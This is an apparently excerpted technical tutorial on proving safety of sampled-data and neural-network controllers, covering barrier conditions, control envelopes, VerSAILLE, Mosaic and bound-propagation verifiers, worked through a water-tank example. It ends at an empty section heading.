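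A *Taylor model* describes the motion during one sampling period with a polynomial in time and the starting state, plus an error interval around it. KeYmaera X proves that the true state stays within this interval by comparing rates of change. Everywhere in the interval, the plant's rate minus the polynomial's rate must fall strictly between the rates at which the interval's two ends move, so the state can never cross either end. Unlike the L × T rule, a Taylor model includes the direction of motion.

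It remains to show that one zonotope fits inside another: the states after one period inside S, and the states during the period inside the safe set. These zonotopes typically have 10 to 20 generators, which is too many for KeYmaera X's general procedure for real arithmetic. A numerical solver instead supplies a *witness*. If the inner zonotope has centre c and generator matrix G, and the outer one has centre b and generator matrix H, the witness is a matrix Γ and a vector β such that

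HΓ = G, Hβ = b - c, and the absolute values in each row of (Γ, β) add up to at most 1.

Any point c + Gλ of the inner zonotope then equals b + H(Γλ - β), which lies in the outer one. Finding Γ and β requires an optimiser, but checking them requires only multiplication and addition. Hellwig and colleagues also prove a version in which HΓ may differ slightly from G if the rows leave enough slack, so the solver can use ordinary rounded arithmetic.

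Both case studies by Hellwig and colleagues have two state variables and one input, with a reading every 0.1 time units. One is a 1 kg mass that must stay within 1 m of a target and below 1 m/s, using a force of at most 1 N. The other is a jet engine model with mass flow and pressure rise as its state variables. The paper gives no proof times, so it offers little evidence about larger plants. Hellwig and colleagues checked the final containments by eye on a plot, although they could have used the witness theorem to prove them formally.

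The published Taylor model for the mass example also covers only undisturbed motion. Its error bound grows by only about a millionth of a metre per second, whereas the reachability tool allows for disturbances of up to 0.1 m/s in the rate at which the position changes and 0.1 m/s² in the acceleration. Widening the error intervals to slightly more than 0.1t for the velocity and 0.1t + 0.05t² for the position fixes this. After 0.1 s, the position bound is just over 1 cm.

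### Barrier conditions for held inputs

Barrier functions need a similar correction. Breeden and colleagues replace the continuous-time condition, that h change at a rate of at most -λh, with a stricter one that the controller checks only when it takes a reading:

rate of change of h ≤ -(γ/T)h - (T/2)η.

Here γ is a constant above 0 and at most 1, and η ≥ 0 is an upper bound on the second derivative of h during the sampling period. Let h₀ be the value of h at the reading. After τ seconds, h has risen by at most τ times its initial rate plus ητ²/2. Substituting the condition shows that h is then at most

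(1 - γτ/T)h₀ - (η/2)τ(T - τ).

If h₀ ≤ 0, neither term is positive at any time up to T, so the state stays safe between readings.

For the tank without disturbances, take h = x² - 100, T = 0.5 s and γ = 1. The rate of change of h is 2xu, and its second derivative is 2u², which is at most 2. The condition becomes 2xu ≤ 2(100 - x²) - 0.5. It permits filling at full power up to x = 9.5. This limit is exact, because the level then reaches 10 just as the next reading arrives. With the pump off, the condition permits levels up to about 9.99. The L × T rule, with L = 1 cm/s, would reject every reading above 9.5, regardless of the pump setting.

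Breeden and colleagues compared several such conditions on a simulated robot steering around an obstacle. At T = 0.1, a condition based on a speed bound shrank the usable safe set by at least 0.54, measured on the scale of h, while the second-derivative condition could shrink it by as little as 0.013. Sampling ten times as often cut the first figure by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. The robot could pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide only with the second-derivative condition.

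*Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (Chaubey, Verdoja et al., 2026) builds the same margin into a safety filter, which changes a proposed input as little as possible to satisfy the condition. It computes η over all states that the plant can reach in one period under any permitted input, so the margin is valid whichever input the filter chooses. The guarantee lasts only as long as some permitted input satisfies the condition. Such an input existed throughout the paper's experiments, but the paper doesn't prove that one always will. A proof would require that some permitted input can move the state inward at a minimum rate from the edge of the invariant, and raising that minimum makes the invariant smaller.

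Shortening the sampling period T can ensure that a suitable input exists. Breeden and colleagues assume that every safe state has an input that makes h change at a rate of at most -Γh - m, where Γ and m are positive constants. They show that a suitable input then always exists if T is at most the smaller of γ/Γ and 2m/M, where M is the largest second derivative of h over the safe set.

These formulas are for plants without disturbances. A sudden gust makes the rate of change of h jump, which a bound on the second derivative doesn't cover, so the engineer has to add the disturbance's worst-case effect on that rate as a separate term.

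In plants with momentum, the input affects position only through acceleration, so if h depends only on position, its rate of change doesn't contain the input. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) handle this case in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* by applying a similar second-derivative bound to a function that combines h with its rates of change.

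Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, avoid derivatives of h in the condition itself. Their controller predicts h at the next reading and requires the predicted value to be below zero by at least the steepest slope of h times the plant's top speed times T. This is the L × T rule expressed in units of h. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) extends the approach to uncertain plants and moving obstacles.

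### Actuators that take time to respond

So far the pump has switched instantly from filling to draining. A real pump can change its control input only at a bounded rate, so the state must include the last input.

Suppose the pump's flow can change by at most 2 cm/s per second. The level error is 9.5 cm, the pump is filling at 1 cm/s, and the disturbance adds another 0.9 cm/s. Even if the controller orders full draining at once, the level keeps rising until the pump drains at 0.9 cm/s. That takes 0.95 s, during which the level rises by 0.9 cm and the tank overflows. If the pump had already been draining at full power, the same level would have been safe.

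The invariant therefore has to limit the pair (x, u). At the upper edge, the condition is

x + (u + 0.9)²/(2 × 2) ≤ 10 whenever u > -0.9.

This is the car's stopping-distance formula, with the level's rate of rise in place of the closing speed. If the pump is filling at full power, the level error must be at most 9.1 cm. As with the car, a sampling period adds a term for the time before the controller can react.

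Tan and colleagues describe an established way to handle such problems, which is to treat the state and input together as a new state and let the controller choose a virtual input. For the pump, the virtual input would be the rate at which the flow changes. Their own method also works when safety depends directly on the input, as it does for a mobile robot that can roll over if its motors apply too much torque. At each reading, their condition uses the current state and the input from the previous period.

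### Where the speed bound comes from

Engineers usually calculate L from the plant's equations, as the largest rate of change over all states in some region, all permitted inputs and all allowed disturbances. For the tank, this gives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 cm/s. An underestimated disturbance bound therefore makes L too small as well as weakening the inductive step. Past measurements alone don't provide a safe value, since the fastest motion in a log is only a lower bound on the plant's maximum rate of change.

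The region must be bounded, because the state of many plants can otherwise change arbitrarily fast. In a spacecraft example, Breeden and colleagues had to cap the angular velocity before they could compute a single margin for the whole safe set. The region must also include every state that the plant can reach before the next reading. Otherwise, the plant could enter a part of the state space where its state changes faster and L doesn't apply.

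A speed bound for the current state is often much smaller than one for the whole region. Breeden and colleagues divide the plant's greatest possible speed at the latest reading by 1 - KT, where T is the time between control updates and K limits how quickly that speed can change with the state. The formula requires KT < 1. For example, if an error x changes at the rate 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1, its top speed at x = 1 is 3 and K is 2. With T = 0.1, the bound is 3/0.8 = 3.75, while the true maximum over the period is about 3.66.

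### Delays and jumps from a learned controller

A network takes time to compute its output, and this *inference delay* makes the reading older by the time the controller acts on it. If the tank's network takes 0.1 s and the sampling period is 0.5 s, the pump may be acting on a reading that is 0.6 s old. The L × T rule then requires a margin of 1.14 cm instead of 0.95 cm.

The engineer can recover part of this loss because the pump's input during the delay is already known. If the pump is running at u, the level error when the new input takes effect will be the reading plus 0.1u, give or take 0.09 cm for disturbances. The proof can start from that range, which again requires including the last input in the state. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) also addresses delay by computing the states the plant could reach.

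An unconstrained network could also switch the pump from full filling to full draining between one reading and the next, even if the level had hardly changed. The hand-designed law changes the pump's setting by at most half the change in the level, so the setting changes by at most 0.475 cm/s over half a second. Continuous-time barrier theorems often exclude controllers that jump in this way by requiring the input to vary smoothly with the state. The condition of Breeden and colleagues does not require this, because the input is constant within each period and η covers every permitted value. The margin is larger as a result, because η also allows for inputs that the network would never produce.

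If the actuator is slow, however, the plant's input doesn't jump when the network's output does. At 2 cm/s per second, the tank's pump needs one second, or two sampling periods, to go from filling at full power to draining at full power. A proof that assumes the pump responds instantly doesn't cover that second.

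## Reusing an existing safety proof for a learned controller

If an engineer replaces the tank's hand-designed law with a trained network, the old proof no longer applies, because its inductive step used the inputs that the old law computes. The engineer can avoid this by proving a control envelope safe instead, as in the train example. That proof covers every controller that chooses only permitted inputs, including a network trained later.

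For the tank, take the safe interval [-10, 10] as the invariant. The next level error, x + u + w, is certain to stay in it exactly when

|x + u| ≤ 10 - W.

With W = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9.1, so at x = 9.5 the input must be at most -0.4. When |x| is below 8.1, the pump can't bring |x + u| above 9.1 even at full power in the wrong direction, so the envelope permits every input. A network can therefore optimize for other goals, such as saving electricity, over about four fifths of the interval.

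An envelope must also permit at least one input in every state of the invariant, or a controller could reach a state with no permitted choice. Kabra and colleagues formally require this of the envelopes their program derives. In the tank, pumping towards the target at full power meets this requirement near the edges whenever W is at most 1. Hellwig and colleagues prove in differential dynamic logic that a robust control invariant set, together with its permitted inputs, gives a safe envelope.

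The network only needs to stay inside the envelope at states that the closed loop can reach. Those states are hard to compute when a network is in the loop, so the engineer checks every state in the invariant instead.

### VerSAILLE, step by step

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE. It works as follows:

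1. Start with a hybrid program for the envelope that someone has already proved safe, for example in KeYmaera X, and take the loop invariant from that proof.
2. Derive a *monitor formula* from the envelope. A technique called ModelPlex produces a formula that relates the values before the controller acts to the values afterwards. If the formula is true, the envelope program could have made the same choice. For the tank, the monitor formula is |x + u| ≤ 10 - W together with |u| ≤ 1.
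3. Form the query "the invariant holds and the monitor formula fails", with the network's output as the input u. For a network g and W = 0.9, this asks for an x with |x| ≤ 10 such that |x + g(x)| > 9.1 or |g(x)| > 1.
4. Give the query to a network verifier, which either finds such a state or proves that none exists.
5. If none exists, apply the transfer theorem: the closed loop with the network has the same safety guarantee as the closed loop with the envelope.

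The verifier analyses a single evaluation of the network and does not solve the plant's differential equations. The guarantee still holds for unlimited time because the envelope's proof already contains the induction.

### Why the guarantee carries over

The transfer theorem follows by induction over control updates. The starting states lie in the invariant. Suppose the state is in the invariant at some update. Since the verifier found no counterexample, the network's output satisfies the monitor formula, so the envelope program could have chosen the same input. With the same input, the plant obeys the same equations, so any motion before the next update could also have happened under the envelope program. The envelope's proof covers all such motions, so the state stays safe and is back in the invariant at the next update.

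To express this conclusion in differential dynamic logic, Teuber and colleagues represent the network as a hybrid program called a *nondeterministic mirror*. The program assigns arbitrary numbers to the outputs, then discards every run in which they differ from what the network would compute. They prove that such a program exists for a very wide class of networks, including those with sigmoid or tanh units. Engineers never need to reason about the mirror, because the theorem covers all of these networks.

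The theorem depends on several premises:

- The envelope's model describes the real plant, including its disturbance bound and the longest time between updates.
- The network reads and sets the same quantities that appear in the envelope's formulas.
- The invariant in the query really is an invariant of the envelope's program, and it contains the starting states.
- The network verifier never misses a counterexample.
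- The network that runs the plant is the one that the verifier checked.

Only the envelope depends directly on the disturbance bound W. If W is too low, an unsafe network can pass verification. With W = 0.6, for instance, the tank's envelope permits an input of -0.1 at x = 9.5, but a disturbance of 0.9 would then raise the level error to 10.3. If the envelope's proof treats W as a symbol, the proof still holds when the engineer revises W, and the engineer only has to rerun the verifier query.

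In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues object that VerSAILLE combines two verification results by hand. KeYmaera X proves the envelope safe, a separate program checks the network, and no software confirms that the two results fit together. A mistake in copying a formula from one tool to the other could therefore invalidate the conclusion.

### Mosaic and polynomial queries

The tank's query is linear, but the braking car's invariant, p ≥ c²/(2B), contains a square. Most network verifiers accept only linear inequalities, which must be arranged as a list of conditions on the inputs combined with alternative lists of conditions that may involve the outputs. VerSAILLE's queries can combine polynomial inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" in any way. Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, to break these queries into pieces that ordinary verifiers can handle.

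Mosaic first adds linear approximations of each polynomial inequality to the query, keeping the original inequality for later use. Suppose that the maximum braking power is 100 and the closing speed is between 0 and 100, in the model's units. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by 200, so a gap of 50 is enough at any of these speeds, and a gap of 12.5 is enough at speeds up to 50. Either of these linear conditions guarantees the quadratic one, but both are stricter than necessary. Mosaic also adds linear conditions that are looser than the quadratic one.

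Mosaic then divides the network's input space into regions that don't overlap and produces one linear query for each, so the verifier doesn't analyse the same inputs repeatedly. For one collision-avoidance network, it produced about 19,000 queries, whereas expanding the logic naively could have produced 39 trillion combinations of conditions.

The linear approximations can cause false alarms, so Mosaic checks each counterexample against the original polynomials. In a small enough region around a counterexample, each unit of the network stays either on or off, so the network reduces to one linear formula. Mosaic substitutes that formula for the network and passes the result to an exact solver for real arithmetic. The solver's problem has at most as many variables as the network has inputs, regardless of how many units the network contains.

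Teuber and colleagues prove that, for piecewise linear networks and bounded inputs, Mosaic reports a counterexample exactly when one exists. Mosaic's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of units. But on two cruise-control networks with 256 units each, it took 87 and 124 seconds, while six general-purpose solvers given the entire problem ran out of memory, returned "unknown", or reached the 12-hour limit.

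### Cruise control, collision avoidance and an airship

Teuber and colleagues tried the whole procedure on three systems. The simplest is a car following another that drives at constant speed. They trained networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error in a simulator, and checked them at following distances up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200 in either direction.

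The larger network chose an unsafe acceleration for about 3 per cent of its inputs. In one example, the gap was about 5 and the closing speed about 25. Full braking would have stopped the car within 3.1, but the network's choice led to a crash. Teuber and colleagues then resumed training, starting about 13 per cent of the runs inside the regions where the verifier had found counterexamples. After two rounds, the network stayed within the envelope except at gaps below 0.08 combined with relative speeds between -2 and 0.1. An emergency brake can take over in that region. Since full braking is always within the envelope, the transfer theorem covers the combination of network and brake for a trip of any length.

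The team also tried four reachability tools on about 0.009 per cent of the states in the same problem. One took 711 seconds to prove that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds, and the other three produced no verdict.

The second plant is an aircraft with a collision-avoidance system. The system uses networks of 270 units each to give vertical advice like that of ACAS X, and its previous advice determines which network it uses next. Teuber and colleagues reused the regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe, so this experiment required no new envelope. They considered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below, with 6 to 40 seconds left before the aircraft come close horizontally.

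Two of the eight cases passed, one where the previous advice was "do not climb" and one where it was "do not descend". Each took about 20 minutes. The "do not climb" case needed the exact check because the linear approximations alone had produced false counterexamples. The other six cases failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one of them, the previous advice was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network's new advice was to descend, and the two aircraft came dangerously close 6 seconds later.

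The number of regions doesn't measure the risk, since a region can be tiny or correspond to a very rare encounter. The two successes don't prove a whole flight safe, because a different network takes over when the advice changes, and every network would need to pass. The analysis also left out "clear of conflict" advice, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples even in the two successful cases.

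The third plant is an airship that must avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. After 1.4 million training steps, the network flew for 30,000 simulated steps without crashing. The verifier still found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, and the exact solver confirmed counterexamples in 72 regions.

The two results are consistent. The simulator drew turbulence uniformly at random, and the unsafe behaviour appeared only under particular sequences of gusts, which random draws almost never produce.

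### A follow-up on highway driving

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the method to a car following another on a single lane, where the car ahead may brake or accelerate at any time. The follower's braking power can vary between a minimum and a maximum, and its reaction time can vary up to a limit. The envelope allows for the worst combination, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as possible and the follower's brakes are at their weakest.

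Their first network, trained in a public highway simulator, had 14,917 counterexample regions. They also ran it 1,000 times from states in the invariant, with the car ahead braking hard and the follower's brakes at their weakest. The follower crashed in 99.6 per cent of the runs. Cars in the simulator seldom brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

Prebet and colleagues changed the training for a second, smaller network. They started 80 per cent of the runs inside the invariant and gave other cars a 15 per cent chance of starting emergency braking at each update. They also simplified the task by fixing the braking power. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car ahead, but the verifier still found 11,059 counterexample regions. Of the simulations started from representative states in those regions, 4,852 crashed in ordinary traffic and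 8,713 crashed when the car ahead braked hard.

These results show that leaving the envelope does not always cause a crash. In ordinary traffic, the car ahead seldom does the worst thing it can, so a network often avoids a crash even after choosing an input that the envelope forbids. But leaving the envelope did lead to thousands of crashes, even though none had occurred in 1,000 random runs.

### Treating the network's error as a disturbance

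An engineer who already has a proof for one particular law, and no envelope, can sometimes reuse that proof directly. The idea is to train the network to imitate the law and treat any difference between them as part of the disturbance. If k(x) is the tank's hand-designed law and e(x) is the network's deviation from it, the next level error is

x' = x + k(x) + (e(x) + w).

The old proof for [-10, 10] holds for any total disturbance up to 1 cm per step. With W = 0.9, the network can deviate by at most 0.1 cm per step. If the engineer raises W to 0.95, the allowance falls to 0.05 cm.

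The limit applies to the largest deviation anywhere in the invariant, while training usually minimises an average. Suppose a network copies the law perfectly except between 9.75 and 9.85 cm, where it pumps at half power instead of full. Its average error over the whole interval is only 0.0025 cm. But from x = 9.8, it lowers the level by 0.5 cm, and a disturbance of 0.9 cm then makes the tank overflow. Test samples can easily miss such a narrow band, so the engineer needs a network verifier to bound the error over every state.

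Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, prove the safety of the car in a crosswind with a condition of this form. The road extends 3 m to either side of its centre line. At each step, the car's controller changes its sideways velocity, using the current and previous readings of its position. An ideal law would set this change to the previous reading minus twice the current one. When we substitute this law into the car's equations, the old position and velocity cancel, which leaves

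next position = wind shift + previous sensor error - 2 × current sensor error + network's deviation.

The wind shifts by at most 1 per step, and each sensor error is at most 0.25 m, so the two sensor terms contribute at most 0.75 m. That leaves 1.25 m for the network. The verifier checks that whenever both readings are within 3.25 m of the centre, the network's output differs from the ideal law by less than 1.25. If this holds, the car stays on the road, its next reading is again within 3.25 m, and the argument repeats.

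A larger disturbance bound leaves less of this budget for the network. If the sensor could be off by 0.5 m, its two terms would take up 1.5 m, and the network's allowance would shrink to 0.5 m.

The allowance for deviation is usually stricter than an envelope. When the tank is at its target, the envelope permits any pump setting, but a network that imitates the hand-designed law must stay within 0.1 of zero. An engineer could let the allowance vary with the state. At x = 9.5, for example, the law pumps at -1 and anything up to -0.4 is safe, so the network may deviate by up to 0.6. Computing the largest safe deviation at every state reproduces the envelope.

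Staying close to the law can preserve more than safety, though. If the deviation is at most 0.05 and W is 0.9, the total disturbance is at most 0.95, and the tank's level error still shrinks towards [-1.9, 1.9]. A network that only stays inside the envelope could leave the water 8 cm too high indefinitely.

### When the guarantee does not carry over

A safe network can fail the check because the envelope is too tight. Suppose the engineer had proved an envelope only for the invariant [-2, 2], which with W = 0.9 requires |x + u| ≤ 1.1. A network that lets the level drift to 5 cm before pumping hard would fail, even though the tank is in no danger. For this reason, Kabra and colleagues prefer envelopes with the largest possible invariant and, among those with the same invariant, the one that permits the most actions. If an envelope is the most permissive one possible, a failed check means that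 some disturbance within the bound could take the plant to a state from which no controller can guarantee safety.

The guarantee can also fail when the state leaves the range on which the network was trained. VerSAILLE lets the engineer limit the query to that range, since few networks behave sensibly outside it. The proved program then includes a test that discards every run in which the state leaves the range. Such a test, repeated in every loop, let the faulty car controller of Selvaraj and colleagues pass verification. The engineer therefore needs a separate reason to believe that the state will stay in range, such as a physical speed limit. In the highway study, the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the range that the model assumed. The query also assumed that each car further ahead was faster than the one behind it, so it did not cover the network's behaviour in other traffic.

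A mismatch between the network's output and the envelope's input can be harder to notice. The highway simulator came with networks that could choose an action called "brake". The written specification described this action as slowing the car, but in the simulator's default setting it lowered a target speed. If a car was travelling at 10 with a target of 20, "brake" would lower the target to 15 and the car would accelerate. Prebet and colleagues had to change the setting and train new networks before their proof applied.

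Finally, any retraining invalidates the check, even if the new network performs better in tests. Vehicle, the specification language that Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues developed, guards against relying on an outdated check by storing a *hash* of the network file, a short code that changes when the file does. The crosswind proof is written in the proof assistant Agda, which rejects it if the hash no longer matches. By 2026, Daggitt and colleagues had extended Vehicle to three more proof assistants, but only one, Rocq, has the same safeguard. The other two, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, treat the network's property as an assumption, so they would still accept the proof if someone replaced the network with an unsafe one.

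## Checking the inductive step when the controller is a neural network

VerSAILLE relies on an envelope that someone has already proved safe. Without one, the engineer has to check the inductive step for the network directly, so the plant's equations go into the same query as the network. Given a candidate set S, which has to be found separately, a network verifier must prove the inductive step for every state x in S and every disturbance w within the bound, or find a pair (x, w) that violates it.

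For the tank, the query is whether x + π(x) + w stays between -10 and 10 for every x in [-10, 10] and every w in [-W, W], where π is the network. The disturbance w is an input alongside the state x, so the proof must cover the whole rectangle of pairs (x, w).

A network with two units is enough to show how verifiers work:

π(x) = -ReLU(x - 9) + ReLU(-x - 9).

ReLU(y) equals y when y is positive and 0 otherwise. This network leaves the pump off while the error is at most 9 cm, and beyond that it removes the excess. If the error is between 9 and 10 cm, the pump brings it to exactly 9 cm, so the worst next error is 9 + W. The interval [-10, 10] is therefore invariant for any W up to 1. Nobody can check invariance by inspection when the network has hundreds of units.

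### Solvers that model each unit exactly

A *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, here a state in S and an allowed disturbance that together take the system outside S. Each ReLU can double the number of cases the solver has to check. Z3 and dReal are two well-known solvers, and dReal also handles functions such as sine, up to a chosen numerical tolerance.

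*Mixed-integer linear programming* gives each unit a variable z that must be 0 or 1. In the tank network, the input y = x - 9 of the first unit lies between -19 and 1. Its output r must satisfy

r ≥ 0, r ≥ y, r ≤ z, r ≤ y + 19(1 - z).

If z is 1, these inequalities force r = y, and if z is 0, they force r = 0. An optimiser then searches for the largest next level over all choices of z. The plant's equations must also be piecewise linear, or the engineer has to enclose them between piecewise linear functions.

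Semidefinite methods describe the same unit with the polynomial constraints r ≥ 0, r ≥ y and r(r - y) = 0. Sum-of-squares programming can then analyse the network and plant together. In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) did this for a real two-wheeled balancing robot with four state variables. Their network imitates an optimising controller that was too slow for the robot's computer. They proved that the modelled robot returns to balance from a region around the upright position. In experiments, the network outperformed a standard linear controller. They expect the method to scale to networks with hundreds of units.

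All of these methods can become slow. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* also attributes the slowness to these solvers making little use of graphics processors (GPUs).

### Linear bounds and splitting

*Bound propagation* replaces each unit with two straight lines, one below it and one above. If the unit's input y lies between l and u, the lines are as follows:

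- If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output is exactly y.
- Otherwise, the output is at least αy, for any α between 0 and 1, and at most u(y - l)/(u - l).

The verifier starts from the quantity it has to bound and works backwards through the computation, replacing each unit with its upper or lower line according to the sign of the unit's coefficient. The result is a linear function of x and w. Its largest value over a box is at a corner, so it is easy to compute. The linear function preserves the fact that the pump opposes the error, which plain intervals lose because they record only ranges. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as one gradient calculation in training.

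If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem. This procedure is called *branch-and-bound*:

1. Put the whole input box on a list.
2. Take a batch of boxes from the list and compute linear bounds on each.
3. Discard every box on which the bounds prove the inequality.
4. Cut each remaining box in two and put both halves on the list.
5. Repeat until the list is empty, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

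On smaller boxes, more units are certain to be on or off, and the lines fit the other units more closely. The verifier α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU. Before splitting, it searches for a counterexample with gradients and then tries a single pass over the whole box. To choose which input to split, it can multiply each input's coefficient in the linear bound by the box's width along that input and pick the largest product.

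The α in the program's name refers to tuning the slopes of the lower lines. The β refers to splitting on whether a unit is on or off, instead of splitting on the input. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that such a split may not tighten the bounds by itself, because bound propagation treats each unit separately. β-CROWN therefore adds the condition "this unit is on" with a multiplier, which it tunes along with the slopes. The program CORA also splits on inputs and units together, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), but it encloses the network's outputs in zonotopes.

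### The tank network by hand

With plain intervals over [-10, 10], x can be as large as 10 and each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The pump setting could therefore be anything from -1 to 1, so the computed upper bound on the next level is 11 + W and the check fails.

Linear bounds over the whole interval can fail too. To bound the next level from above, the verifier needs a lower line for the first unit, because it is subtracted, and an upper line for the second. The upper line for the second unit is (10 - x)/20. With α = 0 for the first unit, the bound is x + (10 - x)/20 + W, which reaches 10 + W at x = 10.

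Cutting the interval at 9 fixes this. On [9, 10], the first unit is on and the second is off, so x + π(x) is exactly 9. On [-10, 9], the first unit is off and the upper line for the second is (9 - x)/19. The sum x + (9 - x)/19 is largest at x = 9, where it is also 9. The next level is therefore at most 9 + W on both pieces, which proves the upper limit for every W up to 1. A cut at -9 proves the lower limit in the same way.

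Tuning α can make the cut unnecessary. With α = 0.95 on the whole interval, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 9.05 + W, which is enough for W = 0.9 but not for W = 0.99. The cut can also be away from the kink. After a single cut at 0, the second unit is off on [0, 10], and α = 1 gives x - (x - 9) + W = 9 + W.

### Disturbances that multiply and sets that are not boxes

In the tank, w is added, so the worst case is always W or -W, but other disturbances multiply the input. Suppose the pump delivers a fraction s of the commanded flow, where s is between 0.9 and 1. The query then has three inputs, x, s and w, and contains the product sπ(x). Verifiers bound a product between planes that form its *McCormick envelopes*. On [9, 10], where π(x) is never positive, one of these planes gives sπ(x) ≤ 0.9π(x), so the next level is at most 9.1 + W, and the weaker pump reduces the margin by 0.1 cm.

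α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, but many invariants are ellipses or other curved sets, described by V(x) ≤ ρ for some function V. Checking the inductive step on a whole surrounding box would often fail, because states in the corners may be impossible to control. Instead, the verifier checks a statement with alternatives at every point of the box:

V(x) > ρ, or the next state is in the box and has V ≤ ρ.

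The verifier can discard a small box once one alternative holds throughout the box. If a box straddles the edge of S, the second alternative must hold slightly outside S as well, so this check also needs some margin. If the disturbance set is curved, the engineer adds "w is not an allowed disturbance" as a third alternative.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives a version that separates the plant's tendency to recover from the push of the disturbance. The verifier proves that

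V(next state) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where κ is between 0 and 1 and ψ(w) measures the size of the disturbance. If ψ(w) never exceeds v, the set V ≤ ρ is invariant whenever v/κ ≤ ρ, provided that the next state also stays in the box. For the tank's hand-designed law near zero, V = |x|, κ = 0.5 and ψ(w) = |w| give ρ = 2W, the same interval as before.

### Why a thin margin is expensive

The tank example also shows how the amount of computation depends on W. Suppose the verifier uses only plain intervals and cuts [9, 10] into pieces of width d. On a piece from a to a + d, the level is at most a + d and the pump removes at least a - 9, so the computed bound on the next level is 9 + d + W. This is at most 10 only if d ≤ 1 - W. The verifier therefore needs 10 pieces when W = 0.9 and 100 when W = 0.99. When W = 1, the interval is still invariant, but the verifier can't prove it with any finite number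 of pieces.

Linear bounds avoid this problem here because the network is exactly linear on [9, 10]. They also leave a gap when the network has many units or the plant equation is curved. For a smooth function, the gap shrinks with the square of the width of the piece, so a margin 100 times smaller requires pieces about 10 times narrower.

Every additional input multiplies the number of boxes. If the verifier cuts each input's range into 10 pieces, a plant with four state variables needs 10,000 boxes and one with six needs a million. A disturbance counts as another input if the verifier has to cut its range. Branch-and-bound reduces these numbers by cutting only where the bounds are inconclusive, but they still multiply with each added input. An engineer who raises W as a precaution can therefore run out of computing time well before W is large enough to make the proof impossible in principle.

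### An intermediate condition between network and plant

Zhou and Tripakis divide the inductive step into two checks, so that a network verifier handles the network and an SMT solver handles the plant. The checks meet at a *bridge*, a condition on the state and the control input:

- If the state is in S, the state and the network's output satisfy the bridge.
- If a state and an input satisfy the bridge, every possible next state is in S.

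A bridge that constrains only the control input is usually too weak. The tank network's outputs lie between -1 and 1, but that range alone allows filling at full power when x = 10. The bridge has to relate inputs to states, as in "x is between 9.9 and 10 and u is between -1 and -0.9".

The algorithm builds the bridge automatically, starting with all of S as a single piece. For each piece, it computes a range for the network's output by bound propagation and uses Z3 to check whether every next state from the piece is in S. If so, it adds the piece to the bridge. If every next state lies outside S, the candidate is not inductive and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it splits the piece and repeats these steps on each part.

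In the test problem, an object moves in a two-dimensional maze. In the noisy version, each move covers between 50 and 100 per cent of the commanded distance. The candidate set is a rectangle, and each network has two layers of equal size.

| Units per layer | Z3 alone | Zhou and Tripakis | Cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 40 s | 0.83 s | 14 |
| 40 | 297 s | 0.66 s | 13 |
| 48 | 3,002 s | 0.42 s | 8 |
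| 56 | over 1 hour | 0.46 s | 9 |
| 256 | over 1 hour | 1.18 s | 23 |
| 1,024 | over 1 hour | 5.23 s | 102 |

Without noise, the method took between 0.4 and 3 seconds. One of those networks, with 128 units per layer, failed the inductive step, and the algorithm detected the failure in 2.2 seconds.

Within each piece, the bridge records only separate ranges for the state and the input, so it loses the relation between them. The calculation with plain intervals therefore applies, and the bridge would need pieces no wider than 1 - W on the tank network. When Zhou and Tripakis wrote, the verifiers they tried could not add a network's input to its output, as the maze's equations require. α,β-CROWN now accepts the plant, the network and the certificate as a single computation, so linear bounds can carry the relation between x and u through the plant's equations.

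### Recent results for neural barrier functions

The certificate can be a neural network too. In continuous time, the verifier then has to bound the network's gradient as well as its value, and multiply the gradient by the plant's rate of change. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends bound propagation to gradients and uses McCormick envelopes to bound the products. The method divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and splits any that remain undecided by cutting their longest edge.

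The six benchmarks include plants with two state variables and a cart balancing a pole, which has four. The new method verified all six on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. On two benchmarks whose networks have two layers of 64 units, it took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal ran out of time on two others. One of these has a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, which the new method verified in 145 seconds.

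The slowest benchmark took 2,147 seconds and 3,026,098 regions, although its network had only two layers of 64 units. The larger network needed 9,142 regions, so the number of units is a poor guide to how much computation the check needs. Most of the splitting happened where the barrier function or its rate condition was close to zero.

These proofs don't cover the choices of a particular learned controller, and the plants' equations contain no disturbance. Adding the controller or a disturbance would make the query larger.

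### What "unknown" means

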